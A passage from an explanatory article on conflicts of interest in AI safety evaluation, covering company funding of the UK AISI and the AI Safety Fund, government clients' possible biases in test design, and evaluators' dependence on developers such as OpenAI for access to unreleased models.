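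The conflict for a recipient is probably small, because the money comes through AISI and few of the projects test models. AISI's own position is more awkward, because it tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic while both companies help pay for its largest grant programme. Both have also promised resources for the government's new biosecurity lab. None of this pays for AISI's tests, but AISI already needs the companies' consent to see their unreleased models, and two British government programmes would now shrink if the companies withdrew.

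Four AI companies helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, which has given grants to Apollo, FAR.AI and SecureBio, so its grants raise a similar question. Apollo has published a ban on extra grants from organisations it evaluates, but the ban doesn't make clear whether a shared fund counts.

### Is a government a neutral client?

All three governments want their AI industries to do well. The EU's AI Office promotes AI as well as regulating it, and the American centre has a duty to protect US technology from burdensome foreign rules. Governments also face outside pressure. In spring 2025, the Future of Life Institute's newsletter covered efforts by companies and the US government to influence the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

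A government may also want a rival's models to look unsafe. The American centre tests Chinese models and is American companies' main contact in the government. A client in that position could bias a comparison through the test specification, even if the evaluator reports every result accurately. Say two models each succeed at a given hacking task 20% of the time. If the specification gives one model a single try and the other ten, and counts any success, the first scores 20% and the second about 89% (1 − 0.8^10, if the tries are independent). Nothing suggests that the centre has done this, but it is worth checking that both models in any such comparison got the same number of tries.

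Regulators and institutes also want their own work to look good. When AISI wanted a review of its risk assessment methods, DSIT hired SaferAI without competition. AISI deserves some credit for asking for criticism, but it chose and paid its own reviewer, and people object when developers do that.

Governments have a large advantage over developers as clients because they don't sell the product being tested. A bad result before a launch can cost a developer a lot of revenue, while officials at AISI earn the same salary whether a model passes or fails. A government also has to deal with the consequences if a dangerous model is released, so it has a strong reason to want accurate results. Governments still have biases, but these are probably weaker than a developer's in most cases.

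Having several clients also helps protect an evaluator's independence. METR could lose its EU contract with little effect. Governments' interests also differ. A result that pleased officials in Washington because it embarrassed a Chinese company would be of little use to the AI Office if it couldn't withstand a challenge from the company's lawyers. The protection is weaker for a team that depends on one client, which may be true of the team doing AISI's hacking tests through Rethink Priorities. It is also weaker if the same few AI companies help finance several of the funders.

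An evaluator with many clients still depends on OpenAI for early access to its unreleased models. Uuk notes that when METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it reported limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. An expert appointed under the EU's July regulation could get such information through the Commission, without needing to stay on good terms with the company.
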